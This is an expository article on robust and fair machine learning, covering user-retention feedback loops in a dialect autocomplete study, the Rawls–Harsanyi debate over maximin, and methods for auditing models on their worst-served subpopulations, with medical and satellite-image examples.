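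The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Fifty workers tried each combination of system and dialect, for a total of 1,000. Each retyped ten tweets, all in one dialect and none from the training data, using an on-screen keyboard with a menu of suggested words. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The share of "yes" answers served as the retention rate, and the satisfaction rating served as a proxy for the loss.

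Running many rounds with people would have been too expensive, so the team simulated the later rounds from the survey answers. They estimated how satisfaction and retention varied with a dialect's share of the training data, then applied the update rule. In the simulation, robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard-American English. If retention ν and the number of new users per round b_k stay constant, a group's size settles at b_k/(1 − ν), so this increase in retention would eventually double the number of minority users.

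The estimates are fairly imprecise. The published error bars show quartiles of resampled survey data, so they are much narrower than 95% intervals. In a direct comparison of two sets of 50 workers, a difference between 0.70 and 0.85 would be about 1.8 standard errors. Combining the five mixtures should reduce the noise somewhat. It is also unclear which survey question measured satisfaction. According to the appendix, it was how happy workers were with the whole task, but a figure caption points to a question about the suggestions themselves.

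Under robust training, satisfaction and retention were higher for the minority dialect than for the majority one. Workers' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The result is encouraging for the method, but it conflicts with the mathematical model's assumption that satisfaction simply follows the training loss.

The study's main weakness is that it did not select workers who spoke the dialect they typed. They copied assigned tweets, so their answers are weak evidence of how speakers would feel about suggestions for their own words. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed 13 Black Americans using Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants reported that such tools failed to recognise common names and expressions, and they found the corrections hurtful and alienating. But attempts to imitate African-American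 English also made them uncomfortable, so better prediction of the dialect might not please its speakers. Many still valued the tools for making their writing more professional. Basoah and colleagues recruited only people who had already used such tools, so their study can't show how many others had given up on them.

The study's use of bigram models also limits what it can show about current technology. A bigram model predicts each word from only the previous one, which gives little indication of the user's dialect, so improving predictions for one dialect can worsen them for the other. A modern language model can infer the dialect from a longer passage, which should reduce this trade-off. The survey is a separate limitation, because answering "no" is different from abandoning a product.

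### Later work on retention

Most later work on retention has been theoretical or simulated. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, used the same update rule to study common fairness requirements. They proved that if gaining users improves a group's treatment, a group whose share starts to fall will keep losing share. Equalising the groups' losses prevents this if loss is what makes people leave, but requiring equal approval rates or equal false positive rates does not. Even a moderate difference in retention matters, because with equal arrivals, retention rates of 0.9 and 0.8 make one group twice the size of the other. Zhang and colleagues also tested their results on income data, but had to add the retention rule themselves because the data did not record anyone leaving.

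People may also react more to a run of bad experiences than to their average. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) includes a simulation in which users leave after several wrong predictions, for example three. If errors are independent, doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% makes three in a row eight times as likely, raising the probability from 0.1% to 0.8%.

Whether leaving is harmful depends on the alternatives. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models users who can move between several services, each retrained on its own users. In stable outcomes, each group uses only one service, and under mild assumptions the arrangement with the lowest total loss is one of these outcomes. In the 90/10 mixture, one service could guess −1 and another +1, and everyone would have zero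 loss. This requires a company willing to serve the minority, and there may be none if the group is small or poor.

Developers who test only on current users may not notice the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how well models generalise when their predictions change existing users, potential users or both. In the worst case, the predictions turn out right for the sample but wrong for the wider population.

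Data from deployed AI tools are consistent with part of the feedback loop. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir et al., 2025) examined usage in 147 countries and economies. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language has little text online, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap to 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the lower group's usage. The 95% interval for that fraction ran from 4% to 38%, and two of the four estimation methods gave intervals that just included zero.

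The loop would widen the gap, but Misra and colleagues found no significant change between 2024 and 2025. One year is a short period, and their data cannot distinguish people who left from people who never started. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) addresses a related problem, the lack of large-scale data on which languages people use with these systems. A direct test of the loop would follow the same users through successive versions of a deployed system, some trained with ERM and others robustly.

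### Rawls's case for the worst-off group

In their ethical argument, Hashimoto and colleagues treat accuracy as a resource that developers distribute among users. They compare ERM to utilitarianism and their own method to Rawls's difference principle. They also borrow his argument that favouring the worst-off group makes an arrangement stable, because minorities then consent to it and try to maintain it. In their model, users express consent by staying. But a user may stay with a bad service because there is no other, so this stability is weaker than the kind Rawls had in mind, which requires people to support institutions out of a sense of justice.

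Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. He argues that they should follow the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists his three conditions for using this rule: the choosers have little basis for estimating probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives have outcomes they could not accept. Rawls also stresses that the choice is permanent. His argument fits autocomplete poorly, because bad suggestions are usually tolerable and users can switch them off. It is more convincing for an essential service that people can't replace.

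Rawls later accepted that maximin alone does not justify the difference principle, even for society as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that another system could guarantee everyone an acceptable minimum and then maximise average welfare. Rawls's main objection to that system is that it could still let the better-off gain at the expense of the worst-off.

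The machine-learning equivalent would be to minimise average loss while keeping every group's loss below a fixed limit. The stability condition supports this approach just as well as it supports minimising the worst-case loss, because it only requires each group's loss to be low enough.

### Risk aversion and the utilitarian reply

Hashimoto and colleagues cite two criticisms of Rawls, besides extreme risk aversion, that also apply to their method. The method focuses on an abstract worst-off group instead of actual demographic groups or individuals, and utilitarianism with diminishing returns offers an alternative.

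In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi makes the utilitarian case using two examples. In the first, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a flight, which might crash. Maximin requires choosing the New York job, however small the chance of a crash. In the second, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug.

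Rawls replied that maximin was meant for the basic structure of society, not for small-scale decisions. Harsanyi objected that the same examples work at any scale, since a government must also decide which patients get scarce medical care. If Rawls is right about this limit, his defence of maximin offers little direct support for applying it to an autocomplete system. Rawls also denied the charge that the choosers are disposed to avoid risk. He thought caution was rational when they could lose their basic liberties and could never choose again.

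Harsanyi proposes that people choose as if they were equally likely to be anyone in society, which leads them to maximise average utility. ERM does this if harm is proportional to loss. CVaR at α₀ = 0.1 suits someone who expects to be among the worst-served tenth of users. It is less extreme than maximin but still gives the worst-served tenth absolute priority. Suppose model A has a loss of 1 for a tenth of users and 0 for everyone else, while model B has a loss of 0.99 for that tenth and 0.9 for everyone else. Both CVaR and the second-moment objective rank B above A at α₀ = 0.1, although B's average loss is about nine times as high.

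A utilitarian can also give extra weight to badly served users if harm grows faster than loss. In the 90/10 mixture, if harm is the square of the loss, minimising average harm moves the guess from −0.8 to −0.35 and reduces the minority's loss from 3.24 to 1.82. Robust training with a fixed threshold η similarly minimises the average of (ℓ − η)₊². A utilitarian who believes that harm is negligible below η and grows with the square of the excess above it could therefore support this training.

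Hashimoto and colleagues do not settle the philosophical dispute. They warn against using the method for loans, criminality or admissions, partly because they argue that fairness is fundamentally a causal question, so a method based only on observed losses can control only limited aspects of it. Prediction error can also be a poor measure of harm in lending. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants may leave because a lender rejects them, but a rejection can have zero loss if the lender correctly predicted a default.

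## Auditing trained models for their worst subpopulation

The worst-case subpopulation loss can also serve as a test score for a finished model, regardless of the training method. An audit needs only the model's loss on each example in a fresh dataset, so it works for any kind of model, including tree ensembles and networks that are too expensive to retrain. Because the data are new, memorising the training set doesn't lower a network's score.

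Li, Namkoong and Xia develop such an audit in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. The auditor chooses a minimum share α₀ and a set of attributes Z that may define a subpopulation, such as age, region or the length of a prompt. The score is the average of the worst α₀ share of the expected losses

μ(Z) = E[ℓ | Z].

This is the covariate-based worst case, with Z in place of the model's inputs. Z can leave out some inputs and can include information the model never receives, such as the true label.

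### The two-stage estimate

The auditor observes individual losses but not μ(Z), and many combinations of attributes may occur only once in the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore estimate μ(Z) first and its tail average second:

1. Split the audit data into K equal parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other parts, train a regression model to predict the loss from Z. Call its predictions μ̂(Z), and let q̂ be their (1 − α₀) quantile.
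3. On the part set aside, compute the CVaR of the predictions at level α₀.
4. On the same part, take (ℓ − μ̂(Z))/α₀ for every example with μ̂(Z) ≥ q̂ and zero for the rest. Add the average of these values to the CVaR.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the K results.

Splitting the data stops the regression from picking out people merely because their losses happened to be high. Step 4 corrects for errors in the predictions. Suppose the part set aside contains 1,000 patients and α₀ = 0.1. The 100 patients with the highest predictions have an average prediction of 2.0 but an average loss of 2.6. Step 3 gives 2.0, and step 4 adds 100 × (0.6/0.1)/1,000 = 0.6. The corrected estimate, 2.6, is the actual average loss of the patients the regression selected.

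If the regression selects the wrong patients, the estimate is the average loss of another group of the same size, which can't exceed the worst group's average. Apart from sampling error, a poor regression can therefore only make the model look better than it is. This bias is small when the regression is nearly right, because prediction errors of size δ misplace only patients whose expected loss is within about δ of the threshold. If expected losses are spread smoothly there, these patients make up a share of order δ of the population, and misplacing each one contributes an error of at most about δ, so the bias is of order δ².

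Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that the final error has the usual order, 1/√n, if the largest first-stage error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). At n = 10,000, n^(−1/3) is about 0.046, and its square is about 0.002, well below 1/√n = 0.01. The estimate is also approximately normal in large samples, so the auditor can compute a confidence interval.

Two further results bound the error for finite samples. The first bound grows with the complexity of the regression model, which makes it uninformative for large neural networks. The second replaces complexity with the regression's prediction error on held-out data, so Z can include images or text, but it adds a term of order n^(−1/4)/α₀. For losses between 0 and 1, with n = 10,000 and α₀ = 0.05, that term is 2 before constants, which is larger than any possible loss.

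*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) proposed a similar estimator that also takes the threshold η from the other parts of the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia argue that its convergence proof is wrong and that the estimator does not appear to remove the first-stage error. The problem may lie more in the proof than in the estimator, at least when η is a single number. The CVaR formula is flat in η near its minimum, so a small error in η should have only a second-order effect.

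### Starting from a required standard

It may be easier to agree on an acceptable loss than on the minimum subpopulation share α₀. The auditor can then fix that loss and solve for α*, the smallest share at which the worst-case loss is acceptable. Bisection finds α* because the worst-case loss never rises as α₀ increases. Every subpopulation defined by Z with a share of at least α* has an acceptable average loss.

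Suppose ten equally common attribute values have expected losses of 1, 2, …, 10. If the standard is 9, α* is 0.3, because the worst three values average 9. Tightening the standard to 8 raises α* to 0.5, so some groups that make up almost half the population fail it.

The estimate of α* is imprecise where the curve is nearly flat. If the worst-case loss rises linearly from 0.95 to 1.00 as α₀ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, an error of 0.02 in the loss moves α* by about 0.16. Li, Namkoong and Xia estimate α* without the correction in step 4, so if the regression underestimates the highest losses, α* will be too small and the model will look more robust than it is.

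Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, also start from a required standard. They define a system's stability as the smallest change in its environment that makes its performance worse than a permitted level, and they prove that stability is harder to estimate from data when the permitted deterioration is large.

### Models with similar averages

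Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. Li, Namkoong and Xia audited four dose-prediction models on data from 4,788 patients, with every recorded feature in Z. Linear regression did about as well as ridge regression, XGBoost and a random forest at every α₀ they tried, down to 5%. A clinic could therefore choose linear regression for its simplicity without raising the worst-case loss. But all four models did badly in the tail, where the loss was up to six times the average. The audit doesn't show whether a better model would help, because some patients' doses may be hard to predict from any of these features.

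Their larger experiment used satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. The team audited the models on images from the same period as the training data, up to 2013, then compared the results with the models' performance on images from 2016–2018. Two of the models were versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. The table pairs each version with a conventional network of similar accuracy and average loss.

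| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Worst-case loss, α₀ = 0.1 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Average loss, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, version 1 | 0.47 | 2.84 | 3.47 | 0.45 | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.48 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 0.40 | 3.36 |
| CLIP, version 2 | 0.51 | 3.07 | 3.54 | 0.48 | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 0.51 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 0.45 | 3.68 |

In both pairs, the model with the lower worst-case loss did better on the later images. The same happened with a third version of CLIP and three conventional networks that all had accuracies of 59% to 61%. One of the conventional networks had a lower average loss than CLIP (2.44 compared with 2.78), but CLIP had the lower worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as α₀ fell. On the later images, CLIP's accuracy was 56%, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, the hardest region, it was 38%, compared with 31% to 33%.

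The average losses were equal partly because the team rescaled the probabilities of the third version of CLIP, raising its average loss from 1.6 to match the highest among its competitors. Without this step, CLIP would also have done better on average loss. The rescaling probably made CLIP's predictions less confident too, which limits extreme losses. For example, a model that gives all 62 classes equal probability has a loss of log 62, or 4.13, on every image. Part of CLIP's advantage in the audit may therefore come from less confident predictions. Rescaling does not change a model's top prediction, though, so it can't explain CLIP's higher accuracy on the later images.

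An audit can also skip the first stage and average the worst individual losses. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) does this for eleven language models from 2024 and 2025. Three language models scored the answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for harms such as bias and misinformation. Two of the audited models had nearly equal average scores, 0.46 and 0.45, but averaged 3.50 and 3.78 on their worst 5% of prompts.

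Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide important differences in the tail. Their results support this only modestly, because ranking the models by tail instead of average swaps just those two neighbouring models. Developers can still use the tail scores to set a limit; a limit of 4, for instance, would admit five of the eleven models. But two of the three judges were also audited models, one of which had the lowest harm score, and a model can also score well by refusing to answer.

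### Choosing the attributes

The choice of Z can matter more than α₀. Suppose half the population is young and half of each age group lives in a city. The expected loss is 1 for young people in cities and old people elsewhere, and 3 for everyone else. An audit by age alone or residence alone gives 2, the overall average, at every α₀. An audit that uses both gives 3 at any α₀ up to one half. Li, Namkoong and Xia found a similar pattern in the warfarin data, where errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one separately.

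Adding an attribute never lowers the true worst-case loss, because every group the auditor could define before remains available. In the satellite experiment, the worst-case loss was moderate when Z contained only year and region, but rose sharply when Z also included the true class, because some classes are much harder to recognise than others. An auditor who expects the mix of buildings to change should include the class, but one who cares only about equal performance across regions could leave it out.

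Including everything in Z makes the regression harder to fit, and if Z contains all the inputs and the outcome, the audit becomes the joint worst case, which is sensitive to noise. But the bound does not cover groups that depend on attributes left out of Z, such as the minority in the 90/10 mixture, whose members have no recorded attributes.

### Changes in practice

Sometimes the concern is that an institution will change how it works while its population stays the same. For this case, Subbaswamy and colleagues divide the attributes into immutable ones, whose distribution stays fixed, and mutable ones, whose distribution may change. They then take the worst α₀ share separately at each value of the immutable attributes.

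One audit tested how a sepsis model performs when doctors order a laboratory test more or less often, with demographics and disease status held fixed. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the original hospital and 23% at a second one. At α₀ = 0.39, the worst subset also had an ordering rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on it was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging but only a single comparison. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis and a model that never diagnosed it would be right about 98% of the time.

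Fixing some attributes doesn't guarantee a realistic scenario. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. With disease status fixed, any α₀ below 0.27 allows a worst subset in which every healthy patient has been tested and no sick patient has, which would not happen in any real hospital.

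Thams and colleagues instead have the auditor specify which probabilities can change and by how much. A parameter vector δ shifts the log-odds of events such as ordering a test, and the auditor limits its length. For small shifts, they approximate the new expected loss by

E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½δᵀHδ,

where they estimate the gradient g and the matrix of second derivatives H from the original data. A standard algorithm then finds the worst permitted δ. They tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The worst shift they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. Its components are readable, for example a rise in baldness among older women from 5% to 11%.

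This makes the scenario easier to judge than an arbitrary subset of the data, but it requires more knowledge about how the attributes arise. The limit on δ also does not correspond directly to a group size. Thams and colleagues warn that an audit can create false confidence if the specified shifts leave out changes that later occur.

*Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) proposes a subpopulation audit that estimates, instead of loss, how much information about the correct label remains after removing what a nuisance, such as a photograph's background, could explain. On Waterbirds, the audit selected waterbirds photographed on water, which the model classified with 92.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 93.2% when the background was replaced with another water scene, but fell to 40.6% when it was replaced with land.

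A low loss in a group doesn't rule out reliance on the background. An audit of average loss could still detect the problem if Z included both bird type and background, because the dataset contains some waterbirds on land. Mansouri also applies CVaR across groups, but uses only four equally weighted groups and a tail of 5%. The result depends on one group, so the experiment doesn't test whether averaging over a tail is useful.

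### From the worst share to named groups

The worst α₀ share is usually a mixture of groups, so developers still need to identify who is in it. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, add a step that describes the members with simple rules. They built a model to predict which hospital patients would deteriorate, then audited it on 60,998 hospital stays with 91 attributes. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who doesn't.

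The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 on the worst 5% of the population. Subbaswamy and colleagues required an AUROC of at least 0.944, which a baseline model had achieved, and found that the worst subset fell below this when it made up about 10% or less of the population. Unlike a bound on average loss, this result does not guarantee that every larger group meets the standard, because they selected the subsets by expected loss and a group's AUROC is not an average of its members' losses.

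A rule-learning algorithm then described the worst 10% and found 13 groups below the standard. The lowest AUROC, 0.81, was for 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. An exhaustive search over pairs of attributes found 748 low-scoring groups, including all 13, though many of the 748 overlapped. The shorter list is easier to review, but the method can miss groups. When the team planted one badly served group in simulated data, the rules identified it in 83% of trials and the exhaustive search in 95%.

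A precise description of a group does not explain why the model fails on it. The training data may include too few such patients, the model may be too simple, or the records may lack the information needed to predict their outcomes. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the first possibility for the patients with anaemia and lung disease by retraining with more of them. Performance improved in that group and overall, so collecting more data would help in this case. They could run this test only because other hospitals in the network had more such patients. An audit cannot reveal a group that is missing from its data, whatever the value of α₀.
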